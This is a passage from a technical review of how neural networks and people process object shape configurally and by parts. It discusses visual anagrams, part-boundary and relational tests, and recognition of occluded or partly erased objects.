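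The flip also affects some shapes more than others. Doshi, Fel and colleagues pointed out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) that it has no effect on symmetric shapes. If the left and right sides of a silhouette are identical, as they nearly are in a turtle seen from above, mirroring the bottom half produces the same picture. A set with many such shapes would make any observer look insensitive to configuration. Doshi and colleagues add that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

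In *3D shape recognition in humans and deep neural networks*, Fu, Tjan and colleagues (2024) tested people and a neural network on point clouds, which depict an object as dots scattered over its surface. When they scrambled the object's parts, people did significantly worse, but the network, which was trained on point clouds, did about as well as on intact objects. When they rebuilt the objects from small Lego-like blocks, which disrupts local shape but keeps the overall form, people's accuracy hardly changed (90% to 89%), while the network's fell from 90% to 54%. Baker's group reported the same pattern for scrambled and sawtooth-edged silhouettes. The point-cloud result, however, comes from a single network that processes dots instead of photographs.

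### Two animals from sixteen squares

Another limitation of Frankensteins is that the flipped figure doesn't depict any real animal, so a network that ignores the change still gives the "right" answer. Doshi and colleagues designed images in which a network that ignores the arrangement must make a mistake. Each visual anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. The patches might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

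They generated the pairs with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each step, guided by a text description. To make an anagram, the program has to satisfy two descriptions at once. At every step, it estimates the noise in the current image on the assumption that the image shows a wolf. It then moves the 16 patches into their second arrangement and estimates the noise again, this time on the assumption that the image shows an elephant. Finally, it moves the patches of the second estimate back to their original places and adds the two estimates together:

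$$\epsilon_t = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{wolf}}) + \Pi^{-1}\Big[\epsilon_\theta\big(\Pi(z_t), t, c_{\text{elephant}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise, and $c$ is the text description. $\Pi$ moves the patches into the second arrangement and $\Pi^{-1}$ moves them back. Because the program uses the combined estimate to remove noise from a single image, the image gradually comes to look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

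The finished picture is 256 pixels wide, so each patch is 64 pixels wide. The descriptions all specified an animal in plain black paint on a grey background, so that colour and surface would not help identify it. The nine animals are bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

A model earns credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. For $N$ pairs, the Configural Shape Score is

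$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, $y$ is the right answer, and the bracket counts as 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A model that guessed at random among nine animals would get both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that ignored positions completely would do even worse. It would give both images the same answer, so it could never get more than one of them right, and its score would be exactly zero.

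Unlike shape bias, CSS doesn't rise merely because a model gets worse at using texture, since that doesn't help the model name two animals made from the same patches.

### What 86 models scored

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models on 72 pairs, or 144 images. Nine animals make 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs of different animals, and the published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 72. The table shows some of them. DINOv2-B/14, SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and ViT-B/16 are all vision transformers. The last column gives the standard error, a measure of how much a score would typically vary with a different random sample of 72 pairs:

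$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{72}}$$

where $p$ is the score as a fraction.

| Model | Learned from | Pairs right | CSS | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | Labelled photographs | 4 | 5.5% | 2.7 points |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 12 | 16.67% | 4.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 17 | 23.61% | 5.0 points |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 | 61.11% | 5.7 points |
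| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 56 | 77.78% | 4.9 points |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 56 | 77.78% | 4.9 points |

With errors of this size, the 95% range for scores between 16% and 78% extends about 9 to 11 points on either side. The five-pair difference between ResNet-50 and the supervised ViT-B/16 could easily be chance, but the 39-pair difference between the ViT-B/16 and SigLIP is too large for that. SigLIP and the ViT-B/16 have the same basic architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy (74.96% and 76.35%), so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to configural sensitivity.

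Doshi and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, which lowers the standard error to at most 1.3 points. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.99 across the 86 models, so the broad ranking doesn't depend on which 72 pairs they first generated. Because all the images come from the same generator, they may share peculiarities that a larger set can't remove.

Doshi and colleagues also tested people in a small laboratory experiment. Participants saw each image for three quarters of a second, then visual noise for half a second, and picked one of nine icons. The highest-scoring models came close to the human score, which Doshi and colleagues treat as an approximate baseline. So the large gap between people and networks in the silhouette experiments doesn't hold for every modern model, at least on this task.

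Across the models, CSS had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The version of shape bias in this comparison already corrects for models that rarely recognise the shape:

$$\text{corrected shape bias} = \sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}} \times \sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of trials. For the two imaginary models in the previous section, which both had an ordinary shape bias of 0.8, the corrected values are 0.25 and 0.8.

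Shape bias and CSS differ most clearly in networks with special training. Training on stylized images and adversarial training both raise shape bias considerably but have little or no effect on CSS. Such networks presumably get better at using local pieces of contour, which would raise their shape bias without improving their use of the arrangement.

### Other routes to a high or low score

A low score can have causes other than insensitivity to arrangement. The anagrams are paintings, while ResNet-50 learned from photographs, so the style may lower its accuracy. If a model's errors on the two images of a pair are independent, a CSS of 16.67% corresponds to an accuracy of about 41% on single images, because 0.41 × 0.41 is about 0.17. That is far above the one in nine expected from guessing, but many of the errors on the other 59% could be unrelated to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues reply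 that even low-scoring models can classify single anagram images, so arrangement must be the main problem. Counting how often a model gives the same answer to both images of a pair would be a more direct check, since that is the error a bag-of-features model would make.

The models also didn't all answer the same way. Most chose among the thousand ImageNet categories, which Doshi and colleagues then grouped into the nine animals. SigLIP instead compared each image with text descriptions of the nine animals, which might suit paintings better than a classifier trained on photographs. This difference can't explain the whole pattern, because EVA-CLIP used a trained ImageNet classifier and got the same score as SigLIP.

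A model might score highly by using features that form where patches meet. Two patches could form an ear in one arrangement but not in the other, and the model could recognise the animal from that ear. Doshi and colleagues call this "border hacking" and test for it with BagNets, whose small squares can straddle a join but can't relate distant patches. The BagNets with squares of 9, 17 and 33 pixels scored 2.78%, 1.38% and 5.5%, or two, one and four pairs. Guessing would produce about one pair, and four or more only about 1% of the time. The joins may therefore help the BagNet with the largest squares a little, but not nearly enough to account for scores of 60% or 70%.

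The same control addresses a small flaw in how the images were matched. Before testing, Doshi and colleagues cropped the pictures from 256 to 224 pixels, trimming 16 pixels from each side. A patch at the edge of one arrangement may be in the middle of the other, so the models didn't receive exactly the same pixels in both images. If the trimmed strips had revealed the answer, BagNets should have benefited too.

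BagNets can't rule out that a model uses medium-sized regions, though. A block of four patches is 128 pixels wide and might contain a wolf's entire face. A model that recognised the face but ignored its position relative to the legs could label the wolf correctly, and could label the elephant in the other arrangement from its head. Farahat and colleagues' results suggest that convolutional networks often work at roughly this scale. A high CSS is good evidence that a model uses spatial relations over distances too long for BagNet, but those relations don't have to span the whole animal.

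### Where the arrangement enters the computation

In a vision transformer, image regions exchange information only through attention, so researchers can test the role of distance directly. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide. Doshi and colleagues restricted which squares could exchange information in one layer at a time. In one condition, each square could attend only to others within one or two steps on the grid, and in the other, only to those further away. The model's summary vector, from which it derives its answer, could still attend to everything.

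Restricting attention to near neighbours lowered CSS sharply, with the largest drop in the middle layers. Blocking only near neighbours had little or no effect. The supervised ViT-B/16, which already had a low CSS, depended less on distant squares. Doshi and colleagues also ran a more severe version, restricting attention in all the layers before or after a chosen point. The middle layers were again the most important in DINOv2 models of four sizes.

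The first condition removes about 95% of the possible connections between squares and the second only about 5%, because a square and its neighbours within two steps make up at most 13 of the 256 squares. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from how much information was lost rather than how far away it was. A fairer comparison would connect each square to 13 distant squares instead of its 13 near ones. "Distant" also covers anything more than 28 pixels away, which is less than half the width of a single anagram patch (64 pixels).

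How a transformer encodes position also matters. Attention alone doesn't track where a square came from, so designers add this information. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned code for each absolute position. Variants that encode the distance and direction between two squares scored between 38.89% and 52.77%, compared with 23.61% for the standard model. If the variants were otherwise trained comparably, this is good evidence that access to relative positions helps a model use the arrangement. The best variants differ by only a few pairs, so the differences among them mean very little.

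Doshi and colleagues also traced how the representation changes from layer to layer, using a measure that works for convolutional networks too. They treated the activity in each layer as a vector and measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They compared 60 pairs of each of three types:

- the same patches showing different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant;
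- different patches showing different animals;
- different patches showing the same animal, such as two wolves.

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two images made of the same patches were the most similar, even though they showed different animals. Just past the middle of the network, images of the same animal started becoming more similar to each other, and in the last layers they were the most similar. By then, sharing patches made no difference. In ResNet-50, images with the same patches remained the most similar to the end.

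In models with a higher CSS, similarity in the last layer depended more on the animal (r = 0.80) and less on the patches (r = −0.70). These correlations are less impressive than they look, because a model has to separate the two images somewhere before its answer to name both animals correctly, so a high-scoring model could hardly treat them as near-identical at the end. The more useful finding is that the shift from patches to animal occurs partway through the network, in roughly the same region where blocking attention did the most damage to DINOv2.

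*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, separates information about position from information about content. In high-scoring models, the geometry of positions stays intact into deeper layers, while the description of each region increasingly reflects its surroundings. This would let a model represent the same dark patch as an ear in one context and a foot in another.

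### Why the squares are not parts

Doshi and colleagues sometimes call the patches "parts", but each patch is an arbitrary square. The same pixels might belong to a wolf's ear in one image and the edge of an elephant's leg in the other.

For that reason, part-based computation and whole-configuration matching can both succeed at the task. A part-based program would find a trunk and four thick legs in one arrangement, and a muzzle and pointed ears in the other. A template matcher would match the first arrangement to its stored elephant and the second to its stored wolf, without representing a leg or an ear. Both would get a high CSS, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test concerns whole-object configurations and doesn't directly probe "part-based compositionality", the building of objects from reusable parts.

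The similarity analysis doesn't settle the question either. EVA-CLIP's last layers lose any trace of the patches that the two images of a pair share, which shows that the model has discarded the identity of those patches. It could still represent legs and ears, which differ between the two images, so the result doesn't show that it has discarded parts in favour of the whole. To test for those parts, experimenters have to change the relations between an object's real parts.

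### When networks learn to use arrangement

The highest-scoring models are transformers trained on unlabelled images or on images with text. Doshi and colleagues suggest that these kinds of training reward a model for connecting local regions with the whole. DINOv2, for example, trains one network so that its response to a small crop of an image matches another network's response to a larger view. To match the response to a whole dog from only its hindquarters, the first network has to learn how the parts of a dog fit together. The suggestion is plausible, but the 86 models also differ in size and in the amount and variety of their training images, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training method.

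Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, controlled the training task directly. They built patterns out of four letters and trained each network on one of two tasks. The classes differed only in their letters in the local task, and only in the layout of those letters in the configural task. Each network was then tested on four new classes. It was given one example of each and had to match a rotated or resized pattern to the right example, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

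Networks trained on only four classes did rather poorly at the configural task, but accuracy rose quickly with more classes, even though the total number of training images stayed the same. Variety in the training layouts therefore mattered more than the number of images. When Jang and colleagues replaced the letters with a new set, accuracy dropped considerably on the local task but barely changed on the configural task, so the networks had learned something about layout that didn't depend on particular letters.

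A network could also succeed at the local task by learning where a particular letter stood among the others, so Jang and colleagues shuffled the letters' positions during training and testing in that task. Networks trained on one task then did poorly on the other, which confirms that the two tasks required different information.

Jang and colleagues also trained networks on patterns in which both the letters and their layout identified the class. In later tests, the networks did much better when only the layout distinguished the classes than when only the letters did. Single units in early layers responded more to particular letters, and units in later layers more to particular layouts. Networks with feedback connections showed no greater preference for layout than networks without them, so a single pass through the layers seems to be enough to produce this preference. Of two networks pretrained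 on ImageNet, the vision transformer showed a stronger preference for layout than the convolutional network did.

Jang and colleagues argue that layout is the more reliable cue when objects appear at different angles and sizes, so any visual system would benefit from learning it. Their letter results show that networks can do so with suitable training, and they found the same pattern with photographs of faces. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained to recognise faces detected changes in both the features of a face and their spacing. All faces have two eyes above a nose and a mouth, so small differences in spacing are useful for telling people apart. Networks trained on ImageNet have much less need to learn layout, because fur or a distinctive curve is often enough to identify the category.

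The experiment with new letters comes closest to testing whether a network can reuse relations between parts. Each letter is a separate part, and the layout remained useful when the letters changed. But a network might treat the four letters as four dark blobs and match the overall pattern. That would be matching the whole configuration at a coarse scale, and it would work equally well with new letters.

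## Natural part boundaries and relations between parts

Visual anagrams rearrange arbitrary squares, whereas other experiments cut or move an object's actual parts. These experiments build on two findings about people. An object broken at a joint looks more like the intact object to them than one broken elsewhere. They also notice a shift in parts more readily when it moves one part from above its neighbour to below it than when it leaves that relation unchanged. A network that computes with parts as people do should show both effects.

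### Breaking an object at its joints

The finding about joints comes from visual search, in which people look for one odd item among identical ones. The more the odd item resembles the rest, the more time each additional item adds to the search. Psychologists call this added time the search slope. When the odd item is a broken object among intact copies, people find it much harder to spot if the break is at a natural joint than if it is elsewhere. The concavity rule could explain this, since a break at a joint leaves every part whole, while a break elsewhere damages one.

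Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, adapted this comparison for networks. They showed a network an intact object, the same object broken at a natural joint, and the same object broken elsewhere. A layer's response to an image is a list of numbers, one for each unit, so they could calculate the distance between any two responses. If $d_n$ is the distance from the intact object to the naturally broken one, and $d_u$ the distance to the unnaturally broken one, then

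$$\text{part-processing index} = \frac{d_u - d_n}{d_u + d_n}$$

A positive index matches human perception. If $d_n$ is 8 and $d_u$ is 12 in one layer, the index is (12 − 8)/(12 + 8) = 0.2. If $d_n$ is 11 and $d_u$ is 9 in a later layer, the index is (9 − 11)/(9 + 11) = −0.1, so the natural break is the larger change in that layer. Dividing by the sum puts layers with large and small responses on the same scale. For people, Jacob and colleagues used the reciprocal of the search slope as the distance. With made-up slopes of 50 milliseconds per item for the natural break and 25 for the unnatural one, the distances are 0.02 and 0.04, and the index is 0.33.

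In VGG-16, the index was positive in the middle layers and negative from about the fourth or fifth of its five convolutional blocks onwards. An untrained copy with random connections didn't show this decline, so learning to classify photographs must have caused it. Jacob and colleagues counted an effect as present only if it appeared in the last layer, which determines the network's answer. By that criterion, VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 all lacked human-like processing of parts.

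Biscione and colleagues point out that the images in this experiment showed only one object, made of two parts, so the index might differ for another object.

A positive index wouldn't prove that a network represents parts, either. Natural joints are often narrow, so a cut elsewhere may cross a thicker section and create more new edge. A model that uses only a bag of local features would then respond more to the unnatural cut and get a positive index without representing any part. The negative index in the later layers is harder to reconcile with human-like parts, but it could have a local cause too. A natural break destroys the joint, including its inward corners, while an unnatural break leaves the joint intact. If the later layers respond strongly to such corners, the natural break will change their responses more.

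Another experiment by Jacob and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible. They made 49 figures, each a large shape built from small copies of a shape, using the same seven shapes at both sizes. People notice a change in the large shape more easily than a change in the small ones. VGG-16's later layers responded more to a change in the small shapes, but the untrained copy responded more to a change in the large shape, as people do. Training on ImageNet had therefore made the network more responsive to local detail.

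### Predicting a whole from its parts

A break introduces a gap and new edges, so Jacob and colleagues devised another test that leaves the objects unbroken. They chose seven objects that can each be divided into two pieces in either a natural or an unnatural way. In earlier visual-search experiments, differences between the natural pieces predicted the perceived difference between two whole objects better than differences between the unnatural pieces did.

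Suppose one object consists of pieces A and B, and another of C and D. The model for predicting the distance between them is

$$d(AB, CD) = C_{AC} + C_{BD} + X_{AD} + X_{BC} + W_{AB} + W_{CD} + \text{constant}$$

The $C$ terms compare pieces in corresponding places, the $X$ terms compare pieces in opposite places, and the $W$ terms compare the two pieces within each object. Seven pieces form 21 different pairs. The model has a $C$, an $X$ and a $W$ value for each pair, plus the constant, which makes 3 × 21 + 1 = 64 unknown values.

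Seven objects don't provide enough distances to estimate 64 values, so Jacob and colleagues recombined the pieces. Seven pieces in either of two places make 7 × 7 = 49 objects. They built one set of 49 from natural pieces and another from unnatural pieces, and in each set measured the network's distances for 492 of the 1,176 possible pairs. They then fitted the model to each set. The original seven objects belong to both sets, so the two fitted models make separate predictions for the same 21 pairs of whole objects. The natural part advantage is the difference in how well those predictions correlate with the measured distances:

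$$\text{natural part advantage} = r_{\text{natural}} - r_{\text{unnatural}}$$

VGG-16 showed little or no advantage in most layers. An advantage appeared briefly in the later layers, but the untrained network showed similar trends, so it isn't evidence that VGG-16 had learned about parts. By about that depth, the index from the broken object had already turned negative. The two tests therefore don't agree on a stage at which VGG-16 represents parts, which weakens the case for taking the positive index in its middle layers as evidence that it does.

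An advantage near zero is ambiguous, however, because the difference is the same whether both correlations are 0.9 or both are 0.3. If a model uses a bag of local features, which is additive, either way of dividing the object should predict the model's distances about equally well. If it matches whole configurations, both might predict them badly. Without the separate correlations, a null result can't distinguish these two alternatives to part-based computation.

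### Two shapes that touch at a point

Biscione and colleagues rebuilt the test of natural breaks for their *MindSet* toolbox, a collection of image sets based on 30 findings from psychology. They replaced the single object in the original test with many combinations of shapes. The basic image shows two shapes touching at a single point. In the natural split, the shapes move apart. In the unnatural split, they stay in contact, but a cut separates a piece of one shape from the rest. The familiar shapes are circles, squares, rectangles, triangles, heptagons and wedges, and the unfamiliar ones are irregular blobs.

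They ran the test on 15 networks, including newer convolutional networks and vision transformers, some trained on very large collections of images with text. They used cosine similarity instead of distance, which is 1 when two responses point in the same direction. In many of the networks, the natural split was more similar to the intact figure than the unnatural split was. In the largest ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the average difference in similarity was 0.125 for familiar shapes and 0.212 for unfamiliar ones.

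Jacob and colleagues' negative result therefore doesn't clearly hold for newer networks. Biscione and colleagues call these the most promising of their similarity results, but say the difference is far from decisive because it appears in only some networks and at varying depths. They find it puzzling that the effect is much smaller for familiar shapes, because people should show it for both familiar and unfamiliar ones.

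The redesign also makes it easier for a network to pass the test without representing parts. When two shapes meet at only one point, separating them creates almost no new outline, but cutting through one of them creates two new edges. A network that responds only to edges would therefore represent the natural split as more similar to the original. To rule this out, experimenters could join the shapes along a broad neck and match the lengths of the two cuts, though they would also need to match how much of the figure moves. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that networks represent natural parts.

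### Moving a part without changing its relations

Hummel and Stankiewicz (1996) studied how sensitive people are to the relations between parts, using stick-like figures made of a few connected lines. For example, a figure might have a vertical post with a horizontal bar attached to its side and a short stroke rising from the bar. In a relational change, the stroke moves down until it hangs below the bar. In a coordinate change, the bar and the stroke move down the post together, so the stroke is still above the bar.

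Hummel and Stankiewicz trained people to identify a small set of figures, then showed them altered versions. People were much more likely to mistake a figure with a coordinate change for the original than one with a relational change, even though the coordinate change moves two pieces and the relational change moves only one. If the pieces move equally far, the coordinate change alters more of the picture.

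The visual anagrams couldn't distinguish part-based computation from whole-configuration matching, but this test comes closer. A simple template would usually match the figure with the relational change better, because more of its lines stay in place. A description such as "stroke above bar, bar beside post" fits only the figure with the coordinate change. A human-like result in a network would still need checking, because moving the stroke below the bar also alters the small corner where they meet. A bag of local features that detected that corner could produce the same result without representing "above".

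Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023), in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, used the contrast to test a possible explanation of why people are so sensitive to relations, which is that relations are such good clues to an object's category that any system learning to classify objects comes to rely on them. If so, convolutional networks trained on large sets of objects should develop the same sensitivity. They examined the internal representations of such networks and didn't find it. Biscione and colleagues, whose team includes Malhotra and Dujmović, report that the two standard convolutional networks in the study treated figures with relational changes and figures with coordinate changes as equally similar to the original.

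Biscione and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that networks commonly remain insensitive to relational changes even after explicit training on the relations. This makes it harder to explain the insensitivity solely by arguing that ImageNet photographs give a network little need to learn such relations.

It does not necessarily contradict Jang and colleagues' experiments, in which networks learned the layout of four letters and could still use it when the letters were new, because the two tasks require different abilities. A network can learn a layout by encoding approximately where each element lies, without giving special weight to the boundary between "above" and "below". For such a network, moving a stroke across that boundary matters no more than moving it equally far in a direction that changes no relation. Jang and colleagues' networks may have learned graded spatial relations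 of this kind without acquiring the categories that matter to people.

### What the newer networks do with relations

The *MindSet* toolbox includes redrawn versions of Hummel and Stankiewicz's figures, with white lines on a plain background. A network passes the test if its response to the original figure is more similar to its response after a coordinate change than to its response after a relational one. Biscione and colleagues did not find this human-like pattern in their 15 networks. The similarities for the two changes were close throughout, with a slight tendency in the opposite direction. In the early layers of ResNet-50, for instance, the response to the original was more similar to the response after the relational change. This may be because the relational change moves fewer lines, and the responses of early layers closely follow the pixels.

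For their main comparison, Biscione and colleagues picked the layer with the largest effect in each network, which favours the networks whenever that effect is human-like. They acknowledge that this is a poor way to establish an effect, because a network with many layers will often have one that fits by accident. They add that a very small p value means little here, since thousands of images can make a trivial difference statistically significant. The test of relations didn't produce the human pattern even with this generous choice of layer, which makes the null result more informative.

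Biscione and colleagues chose most of the 15 networks for their high rankings on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares models with brain activity and behaviour, and they included its two top-ranked models at the time. So a network can predict many human responses to ordinary images without sharing people's sensitivity to relations between parts.

However, a system can compute with parts and still fail this test. The deformable part models described earlier penalise each part for its distance from its usual place. Suppose the penalty is the square of that distance, and both changes move lines by two units. The relational change moves only the stroke, so its penalty is 2² = 4, while the coordinate change moves both the stroke and the bar, so its penalty is 2² + 2² = 8. Such a model uses separate parts and their positions, but it rates the coordinate change as less similar to the original than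 the relational change, whereas people judge it more similar. The *MindSet* result is therefore evidence against human-like categories such as "above", but not against every form of part-based computation.

### Relative size and upside-down eyes

Networks are sensitive to some other relations. Jacob and colleagues tested relative size with silhouettes made of two parts, each of which could be small or large, giving four versions of every object. Certain neurons in monkeys respond more similarly when the parts grow or shrink together than when one grows and the other shrinks, so they respond to the proportion between the parts.

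To find comparable units in VGG-16, they looked for responses that weren't simply the sum of a contribution from each part. If $r_{12}$ is a unit's response when the first part is at size 1 and the second at size 2, and the other terms follow the same pattern, the interaction is

$$|r_{11} + r_{22} - r_{12} - r_{21}|$$

For a unit that adds up separate contributions, this is exactly zero. Jacob and colleagues kept the 7% of cases with the largest interactions, because about 7% of the monkey neurons had shown the effect. In the later layers, these cases tended to preserve proportion, but far less than the neurons did. The effect also appeared, more weakly, in the untrained network. So some sensitivity to relative size comes from the architecture itself, and a network can show it without having learned any object parts.

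Faces provide a clearer case of context changing the response to a part. In the Thatcher effect, a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright but fairly normal when the whole face is inverted. Jacob and colleagues altered 20 photographs of faces in this way and measured the distance between each normal face and its altered version, first with both upright and then with both inverted. Their index was

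$$\frac{d_{\text{upright}} - d_{\text{inverted}}}{d_{\text{upright}} + d_{\text{inverted}}}$$

A bag of features covering only the eyes and mouth should have an index of about zero. In both orientations, one picture has upright eyes and the other has inverted eyes, so the local difference is the same. A network can get a positive index only if it responds to the eyes or mouth in combination with something around them.

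In a VGG-16 trained to recognise faces, the index rose through the layers and stayed high. In the ordinary VGG-16, trained on objects, it was positive in some middle and later layers but slightly negative at the end. The untrained network showed no effect. So the same architecture can learn to respond to facial features in context, and whether it does depends largely on the training task. But the context could be as small as an eye with its eyebrow or as large as the entire face. The effect shows that the network combines features, but not that it represents an eye separately and then relates it to a nose.

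### Sensitivity to the shapes of parts

Biederman's geon theory also predicts that changing a part from straight to curved should matter more than changing how curved it is, because geons differ in features that look the same from most viewpoints. People do find it easier to tell a slightly curved object from a straight one than from a more strongly curved one.

*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* reports that convolutional networks share this sensitivity without being trained specifically to process shape. This result contrasts with the failures on part boundaries and relations. Biscione and colleagues found a weaker version of it in their 15 networks. The layer with the largest effect showed a small human-like difference, but across all layers the similarities for the two kinds of change largely overlapped.

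Even a strong effect would be only indirect evidence that a network divides objects into parts, because the network could distinguish straight from curved contours without doing so.

### Strange drawings and internal distances

One objection to nearly all these tests is that the images are artificial. Networks trained on photographs may never have seen a black silhouette with a gap in it or a figure made of five white lines. Jacob and colleagues reply that such images are also new to people, who still respond to them sensibly.

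This is a good reply to the question of whether networks resemble human vision, but it's less convincing if we want to know whether a network uses parts to recognise dogs in photographs. A network might have a detector for dogs' legs that doesn't respond to anything in a line drawing. Hummel and Stankiewicz's participants also had an advantage over the networks in the *MindSet* comparison, because they had practised identifying the figures before the test and the networks had not.

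It is also unclear how well distances inside a network predict its answers. A distance combines differences across all the units in a layer, but the final answer may depend on only a few of them. Suppose a relational change alters three units that determine the answer, while a coordinate change alters a hundred units that later layers ignore. The coordinate change would produce the larger distance, even though only the relational change affected the answer. Jacob and colleagues got similar results with several ways of measuring distance, but none of these measures accounts for how later layers use the units.

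Using only the last layer brings the measurement closer to behaviour, but in an ImageNet network that layer represents a thousand categories, none of which covers a pair of blobs with a gap between them. The distance between two images of such blobs may therefore reflect which dogs or household objects they faintly resemble. Jacob and colleagues found that several human-like effects emerged in middle layers and disappeared before the end. They suggest that the middle layers might perform intermediate steps required for the final classification, but say that they have no adequate explanation.

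Experimenters could look for relations more directly with a decoder, a small network attached to one layer of a larger, frozen network and trained to extract a particular piece of information. They could train a decoder to detect whether one part is above another, then test it on objects with new parts. Success would show that the layer contains the relation in a reusable form, but not that the larger network uses it for recognition. The *MindSet* toolbox provides decoders, but Biscione and colleagues used them to study visual illusions, not relations between parts.

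### Tests on vision-language models

Asking a vision-language model which of two altered figures looks more like the original tests its behaviour instead of its internal distances. Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs included such questions in a study of 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked 30 questions about natural and unnatural splits, half with familiar shapes and half with blobs, but only about half a dozen about relational and coordinate changes. With six two-choice questions, a model that guessed would get at least four right about a third of the time, so the relational test could reveal very little.

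They analysed both tests in a group with tests of straight and curved shapes. Relative to people, the models didn't perform significantly better or worse on this group than on any other. This result is too coarse to show whether the models share people's sensitivity to natural joints or to relations between parts.

According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), the models were excellent at recognising objects but poor at comparing the lengths of lines or matching unfamiliar shapes. Storrs suggests that their training data contain many named objects but few captions that precisely describe the size, shape and position of lines. Models that recognise familiar objects may therefore not be able to describe the geometry of a new one.

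A vision-language model may answer wrongly because its language half failed to use information that its visual half had. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) introduces a test of whether these models can identify parts, such as a dog's head or a horse's tail, from 2,840 small marked regions in 567 photographs. Some parts may be impossible to identify without the rest of the object. As the title indicates, the language half can also make up for weaknesses in the visual representation, so a correct answer may depend heavily on knowledge of which parts an animal usually has.

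There appear to be no published results on natural splits or relational changes for vision transformers trained only on unlabelled images. None of Biscione and colleagues' 15 networks was of this type. DINOv2 would be an obvious candidate for testing, since it did well on the visual anagrams. A relational test could help establish whether it represents how an animal's parts are joined or only the arrangement of the whole.

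## Objects that are partly hidden

Broken figures and rearranged silhouettes are rare outside laboratories, but people constantly see partly hidden objects, such as a car behind a hedge or a cat behind a suitcase. Such scenes seem like a natural test of whether a model recognises objects from their parts, because the visible parts should still identify an object even when a template of the whole object no longer fits.

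However, a model that uses a bag of local features can also recognise an object when some regions are hidden. If a fence post hides a dog's tail, the eyes and fur still provide as much evidence as before. Therefore, neither high accuracy on partly hidden objects nor any particular drop in accuracy shows that a model uses parts.

### Different models, equal accuracy

Suppose a bag-of-local-features model assigns "dog" 7 points for the head, 4 for the trunk and 3 for the tail, for a total of 14. The next-best category scores 8 no matter which parts are covered, so the model answers correctly if "dog" loses fewer than 6 points. A part-based model assigns the same dog 6 points for the head, 1 for the trunk, 1 for the tail, 1 for the relation between head and trunk, and 2 for the relation between trunk and tail, for a total of 11. Its next-best category scores 5, so it also answers correctly if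 "dog" loses fewer than 6 points.

| Covered | Bag loses | Part-based model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 7 (wrong) | 6 + 1 = 7 (wrong) |
| Trunk | 4 (right) | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 (right) |
| Tail | 3 (right) | 1 + 2 = 3 (right) |
| Trunk and tail | 4 + 3 = 7 (wrong) | 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 (right) |

When only one part is covered, both models get two of the three images right and fail on the same one. They differ only when the trunk and tail are both covered.

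Even then, accuracy alone wouldn't identify the part-based model, because a bag-of-features model that gets more evidence from the head would also get the last image right. Experimenters would need the model's scores as well as its answers to check for additivity, as Brendel and Bethge did. Even a clear failure of additivity wouldn't rule out whole-configuration matching, which needn't be additive either. Experimenters can also control which pieces of the object disappear, or examine a model's mistakes.

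### Lines that people can and cannot restore

Biederman tested people on line drawings of 35 objects with parts of the lines erased. In the recoverable version, the gaps were in the middle of lines, so a viewer could fill each gap by continuing the line on either side. In the nonrecoverable version, about the same amount of line was missing, but the gaps were at the concavities where parts meet, and the remaining ends lined up across them. In one drawing of a cup, the curve of the handle ran smoothly into the curve of the rim, so continuing the lines produced the wrong parts.

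The median error rate for the nonrecoverable drawings was 100%. Even people who had named the intact drawings beforehand failed on more than 60% of the nonrecoverable ones when they had five seconds to look. People made errors on 65% of the recoverable drawings when they saw them for a tenth of a second, but named them accurately when they had longer. Biederman concludes that people can fill in gaps in a fraction of a second, but that no amount of time helps if they fill in the wrong parts.

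This is evidence against simple template matching in people, since a template should fit both versions about equally well. But the nonrecoverable drawings had also lost corners and gained misleading symmetries, so a system that relied on corners as local features would do badly on them too.

Biederman and Blickle tested how corners affect recognition, using 18 objects. They erased 25%, 45% or 65% of the lines, either around the corners or in the middle of lines, without creating false joins. With 65% erased and a tenth of a second to look, people's error rate was 54% when the corners were missing and 31% when the middles were. With three quarters of a second to look, error rates were below 10% in both conditions. Missing corners therefore make recognition slower but not impossible, and the false joins probably caused most of the difficulty in the first experiment.

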